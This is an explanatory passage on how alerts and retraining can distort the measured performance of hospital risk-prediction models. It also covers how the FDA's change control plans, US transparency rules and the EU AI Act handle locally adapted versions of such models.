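Monitoring can also mislead a hospital whose model is working well. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a complication for 200 of every 1,000 patients and a 5% risk for the other 800. The hospital sends an alert for any risk above 20%, and the treatment that follows halves the risk. The hospital later retrains the model on the new outcomes.

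| | Before alerts | With alerts | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted risk in the high-risk group | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Patients who trigger an alert | – | 200 | 0 |
| Complications in the high-risk group | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Complications in the other 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the alerts in use, the model seems to predict twice as many complications in the high-risk group as occur. Its measured sensitivity also falls, from 60% to 43%, because the complications that the alerts prevented no longer count. Retraining makes the predictions match the recorded outcomes, but it also stops the alerts, so 30 more patients per 1,000 have a complication. Recalibration can cause the same harm.

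The opposite can happen with models that predict death. If doctors withdraw treatment partly because of a high score, more of the high-scoring patients will die, and the model will look more accurate than it was.

To avoid this, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Data from the silent period can help, but they become outdated. Withholding alerts from a few randomly chosen patients gives better evidence, but it is hard to justify once the hospital believes the alerts work. Gallo and colleagues, working at Stanford, compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold. This doesn't require withholding alerts, but it only measures their effect near the threshold. The developer of a shared model may also have data from hospitals that haven't switched the alerts on.

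### One product with many local versions

Retraining also creates a legal difficulty because device regulators traditionally assess products that stay much the same after approval. A company that retrains its model at each hospital soon has hundreds of versions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* explains that, under the FDA's final guidance, a manufacturer can describe in its marketing application which changes it plans, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. The changes can differ between hospitals. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without applying again each time. This suits a vendor that tunes its model on site, but it doesn't allow a hospital to retrain the vendor's product as it likes.

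American rules on health software, by contrast, require information rather than approval. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified record systems to give hospitals the information they need to evaluate predictive tools. The Association of Health Care Journalists reported in 2025 that President Trump's repeal of an earlier executive order on AI had halted key transparency requirements, but repealing an order doesn't by itself cancel a final rule. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed removing the rule's requirements on AI information. The same month, it asked for advice on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care (Federation of American Hospitals, 2026). Because the requirements may be removed, hospitals would be wise to ask for this information in their contracts.

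The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring local relevance. It requires the training and testing data for high-risk systems to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A developer could meet this requirement with varied data from many hospitals, so each hospital wouldn't need its own model. A developer that trained a model only on one city's patients would find it harder to defend selling it across the continent.

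These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, a category that has included medical devices.

Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties, which could discourage small hospitals from retraining one. Changes that the original provider planned and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial, so the Act, like the FDA, makes local adaptation easier for vendors than for hospitals.

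Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, but *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* criticises the Act for relying too heavily on user organisations to report problems. A provider may therefore learn least about its model's performance at hospitals that have nobody to check it.
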